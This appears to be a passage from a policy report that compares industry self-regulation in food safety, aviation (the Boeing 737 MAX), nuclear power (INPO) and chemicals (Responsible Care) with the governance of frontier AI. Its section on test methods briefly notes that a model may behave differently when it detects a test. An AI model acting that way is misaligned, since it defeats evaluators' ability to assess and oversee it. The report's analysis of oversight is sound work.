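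Neither audit seems to have used a GFSI-recognised standard, so the outbreaks are weaker evidence about GFSI than about audits that suppliers buy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gives better evidence on payment, from a field experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely than the others to falsely report that a factory met pollution limits. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution. The experiment combined several changes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who paid the auditors.

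Congress responded to the peanut outbreak and others with the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011, six months before the Jensen audit. It requires most food factories to write preventive plans similar to HACCP and gives the FDA power to order recalls. The FDA's detailed rules for growing and packing produce followed in 2015. The Act also created a programme to accredit auditors of foreign suppliers. These auditors face limits on financial ties to the companies they audit and must tell the FDA immediately if they find a serious risk to public health, a duty the AIB auditor did not have.

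### Ingredients that companies clear themselves

American companies have even more freedom over many of the ingredients they use. Since 1958, the FDA has had to approve a food additive before anyone can sell it, but the law exempts substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe, or GRAS. Legislators gave salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar as examples, according to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*. The FDA at first reviewed substances itself but got through only slightly more than 400. In 1997 it proposed a voluntary system, which it made final in 2016, as Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* explains. Under this system, a company decides whether its own ingredient is GRAS and whether to tell the FDA.

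FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* explains that a company relying on scientific studies to claim the exemption needs evidence of the same quantity and quality as it would for approval. But the company judges that evidence itself. If it notifies the FDA and the agency raises doubts, the company can ask the FDA to stop the review and still sell the ingredient.

*Erratum* (2013), a correction to a magazine article on food ingredients, reprints a chart that estimates who had decided by January 2011 that 4,646 substances were "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS). The FDA had decided on 944, individual manufacturers on 1,000, and an expert panel of the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association, a trade body, on the other 2,702. The FDA monitors this panel's decisions but does not review them. This is close to private interest government, because food manufacturers generally accept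 the panel's decisions and the state lets them rely on those decisions instead of its own approval.

Neltner, Alger and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food*, examined all 451 notices that companies had voluntarily sent the FDA between 1997 and 2012. They assessed conflicts of interest using criteria that the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, had developed for medical research. One of the researchers classified each notice by who had made the safety decision, and an outside contractor rechecked a random 15 percent. By these criteria, a manufacturer's employee was the most likely to put the company's financial interest first, followed by an employee of a consulting firm and then an expert panel chosen for that one decision. A standing panel chosen by a third party would have been more independent, but no company had used one.

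Two of the researchers later repeated much of the exercise with newer notices. *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) covered 403 notices from 2015 to 2020.

| | 1997–2012 | 2015–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices examined | 451 | 403 |
| Decision by a manufacturer's employee | 22% | 30% |
| Decision by a consulting firm's employee | 13% | 13% |
| Decision by an expert panel | 64% | 57% |
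| Expert panels | 290 | 232 |
| Seats held by the most frequent panellists | 43%, by ten people | 46%, by seven people |

One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels in the first period. An expert who often finds ingredients unsafe may not get more work, so experts who depend on panels for their income have a reason to agree with the manufacturer. A critic quoted in NutraIngredients-USA's *Conflicts of interest are ‘ubiquitous’ in GRAS determinations, alleges study* said the researchers should be pleased that such a distinguished toxicologist had taken part. Neltner and colleagues accepted that experience might help a panel, but doubted there was a shortage of other experts.

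Neither study shows that the panels approved unsafe ingredients. The 2013 study measured who employed the decision-makers and did not re-examine the science. It also covered only companies that had chosen to notify the FDA, and those that did not may have been less careful. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Workshop on Potential Conflict of Interest in GRAS Additive Decisions* (2013) reports only one case in fifteen years in which the FDA asked for a safety decision that it had not received. The request concerned alcoholic drinks with added caffeine and followed reports of injuries and deaths among young drinkers. None of the four companies the FDA contacted had made a GRAS decision.

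Guidance alone does not seem to have changed much. In 2017 the FDA published draft advice on choosing panels. It recommended keeping organisers off their own panels and avoiding permanent groups of experts. Matouskova and colleagues found that none of the panels from 2018 to 2020 followed it. The advice was still a draft then and never became binding, so companies faced no penalty for ignoring it.

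The European Union allows companies to use only additives on an official list, and has no GRAS ("generally recognized as safe") route. The European Food Safety Authority evaluates each additive before the Commission decides whether to list it. Companies usually supply the studies for these evaluations, but people who work for an affected industry cannot sit on the authority's panels. In 2012 the authority checked nearly 7,000 declarations of interest and prevented 276 potential conflicts, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts.

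### The proposed rule of August 2026

On 10 August 2026, the FDA proposed to make notification compulsory, with exceptions such as uses it has already reviewed. Comments close on 9 December, according to the Federal Register's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026). Companies would still decide for themselves whether an ingredient is safe, and could sell it before and during the FDA's review. National Law Review's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* explains that a final rule would take effect 60 days after publication and give companies another 18 months to comply. If the FDA published the rule on 1 July 2027, companies would have until about the end of February 2029.

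The proposed penalty for not notifying the FDA is weak. Mondaq's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026) reports that under the August text, a company that fails to notify could keep selling, but the FDA would take the failure into account when choosing which products to investigate. In July, the government's regulatory agenda had mentioned a presumption that certain uses were not GRAS, according to Venable's *New Details Emerge on FDA's GRAS Rulemaking* (2026). The FDA may have chosen a weaker penalty because its powers are uncertain. AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* expects a serious legal challenge, partly because the FDA acknowledged in 2016 that it had no express authority to require notices.

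Under the proposal, companies could for one year submit a short filing, without the supporting safety data, for ingredients already on the market. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, called the proposal an important step but said that the FDA would still lack a full picture of the chemicals already in food. Officials would at least learn the names of ingredients they had never reviewed. In 2022, nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil meal, and the company that sold it blamed tara flour, which the FDA had not reviewed. The FDA decided in 2024 that tara flour did not qualify as GRAS.

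New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the use of many self-certified ingredients unless the company first filed a detailed report for a public database. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NY Governor Vetoes State's Food Safety And Chemical Disclosure Act* (2026), she cited the cost, the federal government's traditional role, the FDA's proposal, and a separate ban on an additive in flour that most pizza and bagel makers use. The FDA's proposal lacked a strong penalty like the one in New York's bill.

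### When sharing the work succeeds

Garcia Martinez, Fearne and colleagues (2007), in *Co-regulation as a possible model for food safety governance*, note that industry can take part at different stages of regulation, from setting a standard to monitoring and enforcing it. For example, a government might let a trade body write a guide but do the inspections itself. They suggest that officials could improve safety at lower cost by relying on good private controls where these exist and concentrating on other businesses. Britain does this on farms, where members of recognised assurance schemes get far fewer public hygiene inspections than non-members.

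The saving is real only if the private scheme checks what the inspectors would have checked. The control of Dutch eggs, which *The metagovernance of co-regulation* (2015) treats as a case of co-regulation, shows the risk. Most Dutch egg farms belonged to a private quality scheme, but in 2017 the authorities found that a cleaning company had been using fipronil, an insecticide banned around food animals, in henhouses across the country. An official inquiry under the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager criticised the industry, the private scheme and the public regulator, which had not acted quickly on an earlier tip.

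Tetty Havinga's *Private Regulation of Food Safety by Supermarkets* (2006) emphasizes retailers' economic power. A supplier that refuses a supermarket's rules can lose a large share of its sales, which may be a heavier penalty than a fine. The supermarket cares about safety because its name is on the packet and it may have to defend itself in court. Its power protects the public much less when it does not expect blame, for example because an illness takes twenty years to develop.

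### What carries over to frontier AI

A frontier developer's safety framework resembles a HACCP plan. The developer identifies the dangers, chooses tests and limits, and decides what to do when a model exceeds those limits. Experience with food safety suggests that checking whether a developer follows its framework, as Google's FARO would do at first, is easier than judging whether the framework is good enough. Somebody outside the company has to be able to recognise a bad plan, like the South Wales butcher's, and this takes rarer skills for AI than for a butcher's shop.

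The problem of the paid auditor applies to AI almost unchanged, because under the White House accord each company hires its own external auditor, as the Peanut Corporation did. The changes tested in Gujarat (assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central fund and rechecking their work) need no special knowledge of AI, though random assignment would offer less protection with few qualified auditors and only a handful of developers. The Jensen Farms case shows that paying auditors differently will not help if the standard lets them pass something dangerous.

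Compulsory notice also makes sense for AI, because an agency cannot question a safety decision it doesn't know about, whether the decision concerns a flour or a model that a developer uses only internally. The GRAS proposal suggests keeping the notice short for products already in use, but setting a real penalty for failing to give it.

Harm from food is much easier to trace than harm from AI. American laboratories compare the genetic fingerprints of bacteria from patients across the country, so officials can link a few cases in distant states to one factory. AI developers keep logs, which can help in a similar way when an agent breaks into a computer system. Establishing that a model's advice had helped someone build a weapon would be much harder, especially if that person ran a downloaded copy of the model. Even in food, harm that develops slowly is hard to trace. Partially hydrogenated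 oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, counted as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) until 2015, long after researchers had linked them to heart disease.

Food regulators also learn from frequent failures. The CDC has estimated that about 48 million Americans a year get ill from food, and most recover. Each outbreak gives officials a chance to find a weak rule before a worse outbreak happens. The AI break-ins of 2026 gave officials a similar warning. But some dangers described in developers' frameworks, such as loss of control, might cause few survivable accidents, so a system that improves mainly after accidents is a poor choice for them.

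Food safety and AI safety also differ in their test methods. Laboratories agree on how to find *Salmonella*, and bacteria do not behave differently when tested. With a random sample, an inspector can calculate the chance of missing a contaminated meal. AI evaluators cannot calculate the chance of missing a failure this way, because attackers look for the rare prompt that works, and a model may behave differently if it detects a test. An AI standard that prescribed today's tests as firmly as food rules prescribe a cooking temperature could therefore become outdated quickly. Process controls, such as limits on what an agent can access, depend less on accurate tests.

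The food market also has many producers and a few powerful buyers, while frontier AI has a few powerful producers. A supermarket can drop one peanut supplier and find another within weeks. A hospital or software company that depends on one AI model has fewer alternatives and little ability to inspect the model. Governments and the largest corporate customers could demand audits as Walmart did, particularly if they acted together. But the three companies planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI are suppliers, as the Peanut Corporation was, and no group of buyers has yet taken on the retailers' role.

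## Industry rule-making in aviation, nuclear power and chemicals

In aviation, nuclear power and chemicals, as in frontier AI, a single accident can kill many people and turn the public against the whole industry. The American government shares safety work with companies in all three sectors but gives them different jobs. Aircraft makers' employees certify designs on the government's behalf, nuclear operators inspect one another, and chemical companies wrote a code of conduct and at first assessed their own compliance.

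### Aircraft makers that certify for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety requirements for aircraft, with advice from committees that include manufacturers. Some of the technical detail comes from RTCA, a non-profit that brings together engineers from industry and government. For example, the FAA accepts RTCA's standard for airborne software as one way to meet its rules.

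Checking a new aircraft against these requirements takes more engineers than the FAA has, so the agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work. The practice is older than the FAA. Under the earlier system, the FAA appointed individual engineers at a company, and each dealt directly with an FAA specialist. In 2005 it introduced Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorises the company, and the company selects and manages the people who act for the FAA. Boeing adopted this system in 2009. Its ODA unit grew to about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45.

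At the start of a project, the manufacturer proposes how it will show that the design meets each requirement, and the FAA decides which parts to review itself. The company's authorised representatives review the rest and sign on the FAA's behalf, so they judge whether their own employer has complied.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

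FAA guidance requires more reliability where a failure would do more harm. A "major" failure should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" one should occur no more than once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, MCAS's reliance on a single sensor would have been unacceptable under the same guidance.

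Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption, because in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful so it would also work at low speeds, but did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. It also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the airline's pilots needed it.

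The FAA certified the first MAX on 8 March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control.

### What the inquiries found

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation in which the committee received about 600,000 pages of records. It blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main factors, meaning that the employees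 who were supposed to represent the FAA also had to answer to Boeing.

In 2013 Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system, because presenting it as new could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They consulted an authorised representative, who agreed. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

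Democratic staff wrote the House report, so its harsh tone may partly reflect politics. But a panel of aviation authorities from several countries had reached similar conclusions in October 2019. It found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives and that the FAA had never assessed MCAS as a complete system. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary was more favourable in January 2020. It judged delegation effective and recommended that the FAA keep it. American passenger airlines' very good safety record over the previous decade supported that view.

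Delegation also doesn't explain two of the FAA's decisions, and a larger staff would not have prevented them. After the first MAX crash, the agency's own analysts estimated that without a fix the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In an earlier dispute over whether engine debris could cut the rudder cables, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists.

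Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure replied that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system itself was flawed. The case is hard to judge by Streeck and Schmitter's test for capture, which is whether the state can still intervene. The FAA kept the legal power to refuse a certificate or ground a plane, but it had come to depend on Boeing to tell it when to use that power.

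### The 2020 reform and later practice

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over the people who act on its behalf. The FAA must now approve each new representative at manufacturers of large aircraft and provide advisers for the representatives to consult. A company that interferes with the representatives' work can face a civil penalty. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, and the FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the review of a critical feature.

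These changes directly address what went wrong on the MAX, but they could not quickly change how Boeing employees expected managers to treat them. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made retaliation less likely but still possible. It also found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently.

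On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it in place. Nobody died. The FAA limited Boeing's production and ran 89 checks on its 737 manufacturing, of which Boeing failed 33. The accident showed how much the FAA still relied on Boeing's own quality checks. It provides little evidence about the new rules for certifying designs, because the fault was in manufacturing.

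Since 2019 the FAA had also done the final safety check on each new MAX itself instead of leaving it to Boeing. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of these checks, with the agency and Boeing alternating weeks. This lets officials compare their findings with Boeing's. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes similar double examinations for AI.

### Nuclear operators as one another's inspectors

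On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation, and part of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but nobody had made sure that operators elsewhere learned from it.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a study that found a fall in the combined market value of American electric utilities. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. INPO's founding chairman said that each company was "a hostage of each other licensee", and the political scientist Joseph Rees took the title of his 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, from that remark.

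Every company that runs an American nuclear power plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities spends around two weeks at each plant. They watch operators at work, interview staff and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which exceed the legal minimum. The visiting engineers know where a plant is likely to cut corners because they run similar plants, and they bring good ideas back to their own. INPO also collects reports of equipment failures and near misses and sends the lessons to all its members. Such lessons might have helped the operators at Three Mile Island if they had been shared before the accident.

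The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives each plant a rating from 1, the best, to 5. It presents the ratings at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives but does not publish them. An executive whose plant has done badly then has to face colleagues who know that an accident there could force their own plants to close.

The rating also affects what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident at one plant causes more damage than that plant's liability insurance covers. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million for each reactor.

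The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the legal rules, keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut a plant down. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had twice shown the NRC INPO's assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown.

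The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then condemned the management in a letter to the company, and its top executives soon left. Pressure from the other operators had much more effect once the plant was losing money every day.

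### Did INPO make plants safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and well below one a year by around 2000. These shutdowns happen when the protection system detects a problem. Plants produced less than 60 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 percent by the early 2000s. The drop in shutdowns suggests better maintenance and fewer mistakes, but it does not prove that a severe accident has become less likely.

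King and Lenox report that Rees considered INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. The NRC issued many new requirements after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and from the late 1990s many plants sold electricity in competitive markets, where they lost revenue every day they were out of service. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of their research on chemicals, that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to join such a programme at the same time. Researchers then have no non-members to compare members with, as is the case with INPO.

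Serious faults could go unnoticed even with INPO and the NRC watching. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had, over years, eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining, never meant to hold the pressure by itself, had prevented a leak. The NRC had suspected that reactors of this type might have cracks in the lid and had wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until February.

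Nuclear operators also had unusually little reason to keep secrets from one another, because in the 1980s most were local monopolies and could not take one another's customers. King and Lenox count this limited competition and the small number of companies among INPO's advantages. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete for the same customers. An engineer from one developer who spent two weeks inspecting another could take back training methods worth far more than the safety advice.

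In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) proposes applying the insurance part of this arrangement to AI. The government would require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, in a way that encourages them to form a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owned. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks such a mutual is unlikely to form without a mandate. It would have neither a record of AI catastrophes nor an agreed inspection on which to base premiums, a problem nuclear insurers partly avoided.

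### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its members approved in October 1989. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what kind of programme companies had to run but did not set the results it should achieve. For example, one code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could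 in principle comply by using less office paper.

Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had expelled none by the time King and Lenox studied it. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

### King and Lenox's comparison

King and Lenox used data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996 to test whether Responsible Care worked. Membership grew from 130 of these firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the plants.

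The emissions data came from the same federal reports that Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett used. Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. The government requires an emergency response if a plant accidentally releases one pound of the most dangerous chemicals or 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and they counted those two amounts as equal.

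King and Lenox estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, then scored each plant by how far its actual emissions differed from that estimate. They adjusted for size because comparing total emissions would have made every large plant look bad. If plants with 200 workers normally released 1,000 weighted units, one that released 1,300 would get a poor score and one that released 700 would get a good score. They combined the plant scores into a score for each firm, giving its larger plants more weight.

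Firms that joined Responsible Care were on average dirtier for their size and branch of the industry than firms that did not. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals. In the simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, this difference was no longer statistically significant. However, few firms joined or left after 1990, so that test had limited power to detect an effect. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm.

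The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members began to improve faster, while members kept improving at about their old pace. Anyone who looked only at members could have reported falling pollution and credited Responsible Care.

### Later findings on pollution and accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected that King and Lenox had not fully accounted for firms' reasons for joining. Companies that found it hard to cut pollution might have joined to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. To correct for this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used factors that made a firm more likely to join but should not have directly affected the plant being studied, such as regulations that applied to the firm's other plants.

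The correction made the result worse for Responsible Care. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 percent a year across the sample, so the difference equalled roughly four years of reductions.

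The same economists found the opposite for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership in the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, estimated that it prevented only 0.66 accidents a year for every 100 plants.

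A likely explanation is that an explosion injures the company's own workers and destroys its own equipment, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A company therefore has a reason to follow other members' advice on preventing explosions, whether or not anyone checks. For AI, this suggests that a voluntary code could work fairly well against the theft of a developer's model, which would hurt the developer directly. It would probably do less to prevent harm to people who never use the model.

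Campaigners also checked whether members kept a simpler promise, to make their safety and environmental policies public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) recounts that in 1992 a public interest group telephoned 192 Responsible Care plants with nine questions about these policies. Of the 58 percent that responded, only 17 percent answered all nine. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other chemical companies. Like INPO's reviews, these were done by people from the industry, but they were not audits and did not identify violations of the law. When the group repeated its calls in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information.

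In 2002 the association decided to require its members to be certified by outside auditors from 2005, with renewal every three years. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* quotes King as saying that his work with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. He recommends, above all, pressure from government or campaigners and impartial checks, often by outsiders.

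Outside checks alone seem to have made little difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no such effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But the auditors certified management systems, so a plant could pass by following its procedures even if they did little to reduce pollution.

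The association gives a more positive account. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) reports that the most serious category of process accidents, such as large leaks, has fallen by 24 percent among members since 2017, and that outside auditors have done more than 2,000 audits since 2004. The figures include no comparison with other companies, so they cannot show how much Responsible Care contributed to the decline.

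### The three sectors compared with frontier AI

| | Aviation | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | FAA, with industry committees | NRC for legal rules, INPO for higher standards | Trade association | Mostly each developer in the US; outside experts wrote the EU code |
| Who checks | Manufacturers' employees, under the FAA | Other operators and INPO, plus NRC inspectors | Companies themselves, then outside auditors | Developers and auditors they hire; the AI Office in Europe |
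| Penalty for failure | Fines, loss of certification or grounding | Higher premiums, pressure from other executives, shutdown | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Fines in the EU and California; none announced for the planned US standards body |
| Does one firm's accident hurt all? | Partly, though rivals may gain sales | Yes, through public opinion and shared liability | Yes, especially after Bhopal | Probably, though rivals may gain customers |
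| Outcome | Good general record, but two crashes after failed oversight | Large improvement, cause uncertain | No clear gain on pollution, mixed results on accidents | Too early to judge |

American developers' safety frameworks most resemble Responsible Care, because each company sets its own targets. INPO sets common standards for all its members. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could do the same if its founders agreed on requirements that some of them did not already meet.

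The checks on frontier models most resemble Boeing's, because the people who know most about a model work for its developer, as Boeing's authorised representatives worked for Boeing. The licences that Mark Thomas proposes for AI safety officers would give them some protection that Boeing's representatives lacked. But if an officer's pay and promotion still depended on the developer, she would need someone in government to call before a release, and that person would need to understand the problem.

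Penalties for AI developers differ most from those in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant, but no American agency has a comparable general power to stop the release of a model. Developers that sell in Europe face a stronger threat from the EU's AI Office.

One AI developer's accident could hurt the others, depending partly on what caused it. If an AI agent caused a disaster through a weakness common to all models, customers and legislators might turn against the whole industry, as they did after Three Mile Island. If the cause was one company's carelessness, its customers could move to a rival within days. Airlines that wanted to replace the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, had to wait years for an Airbus, and nuclear operators could not take each other's customers at all.

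The law required chemical companies to publish each plant's emissions, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care, so researchers could discover that the programme was not reducing pollution. AI companies face no equivalent requirement. California will publish only anonymised summaries of the incidents that developers report, so nobody will be able to use them to compare companies that join a standards body with those that don't.

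## Whether developers' interests and the public's coincide

Frontier AI developers have good reasons to avoid a disaster, which could drive away customers, bring lawsuits and perhaps destroy the whole business. But most of the harm would fall on other people, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on safety. Developers acting together would probably do better than one acting alone, though under some conditions they would do worse.

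### An illustrative model

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a developer spends *x* on safety, and the chance that its models cause a disaster is 1/(1 + *x*). With no spending, a disaster is certain. Spending 1 cuts the chance to 50 percent and spending 9 cuts it to 10 percent, so each further unit reduces the chance by less than the one before. The disaster would cause harm of 10,000, and the developer would bear a share of it through lawsuits, lost sales and damage to its own business.

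The developer wants to minimise its spending plus its share of the expected harm. It keeps spending as long as one more unit lowers its expected loss by more than one unit, so it stops at the square root of (share × 10,000), minus 1. A developer that bears 4 percent of the harm spends 19 (the square root of 400, minus 1), which leaves a risk of 1 in 20, or 5 percent.

One developer's disaster could also hurt the others, as the Three Mile Island accident hurt uninvolved utilities. Suppose the developer would bear 4 percent of the harm and the other members of an industry body would bear 21 percent. A developer acting alone would ignore the others' losses, but a body setting one standard for everybody would count the full 25 percent.

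| Who chooses the spending | Share of the harm counted | Spending | Remaining risk | Spending plus all expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | 4% | 19 | 5% | 519 |
| Industry body | 25% | 49 | 2% | 249 |
| Society as a whole | 100% | 99 | 1% | 199 |

Raising a member's spending by 30, from 19 to 49, lowers the expected harm by 300. The members would have borne a quarter of that harm, or 75, so they have reason to agree. Spending another 50, to reach 99, would lower the expected harm by another 100. Society would gain, but the members would save only 25, so they refuse. Engineers who argued against the stricter standard could give honest figures about its cost to their companies and still be arguing against the public interest.

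A developer's share may be small because it cannot pay out more than it owns. Trout lists this problem, which lawyers call judgment-proofness, among the reasons that companies take too little care. Suppose the developer has 400 to lose, which is 4 percent of a harm of 10,000. If the harm were 40,000, the developer would still spend 19, but the best amount for society would rise to 199. The gap between the two therefore grows with the size of the harm.

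Trout also expects developers to invest too little in safety research because rivals benefit from it without paying, and because founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. If the developer in the example believed that a disaster would do only a quarter of the harm it actually would, it would spend 9 and leave a risk of 10 percent.

### When a joint body could do worse

The body improves on lone developers only because a disaster at one member hurts the others. If customers of the developer at fault moved to its rivals, the rivals would gain. Suppose the developer at fault lost an amount equal to 4 percent of the harm and its rivals gained 3 percent. The members together would then lose only 1 percent, and their best joint standard would be to spend 9 and leave a risk of 10 percent, twice the risk a lone developer would accept.

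The model also leaves out competition over safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a "race to the top" in which companies copy one another's responsible practices. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that other companies then become much more interested in that practice. A common standard could end this competition if members treated meeting it as enough. They might even prefer such a standard because each could stop worrying that a rival would win staff or customers by doing more.

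If the standard made members slower or more expensive, some customers would switch to a developer outside the body. An outsider that spent 4 on safety would leave a risk of 20 percent. If a legislature dropped a bill because the body existed, the body should be compared with that law, not with developers acting alone. A body that spends 49 would be a poor substitute for a law that would have required 79.

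The model leaves out the benefits of AI. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, every month of delay harms patients, and the best level of spending for society may be lower than 99. Companies that agree to slow down together may also be able to charge more for the models they already sell. A joint body could therefore be too cautious as well as too lax, particularly if its members profit from the delay.

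### How strict the rules should be

The model describes one conflict, over how much safety the rules should require. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried that industry would get weak rules or none, whereas public debate about regulatory capture often assumes that large companies want strict rules to keep out competitors.

The experts, interviewed in January and February 2024, included a current and a former congressional staff member, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the EU and Britain. They said a company could weaken a rule, for example, by obtaining an exemption for itself, moving duties from the developer of a model to the businesses that use it, or raising the computing threshold so that the law covers fewer models. Most did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

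The experts disagreed about why a company might support regulation. One thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another, who had worked in Congress, suggested that large companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors would have to spend more. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

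These interviews are better evidence of what informed outsiders feared than of what companies did. The sample was not random, and it excluded anyone who then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Wei and colleagues also studied only harmful influence. They interviewed the experts before any government was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts could say little about enforcement.

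### Incumbents, entrants and open models

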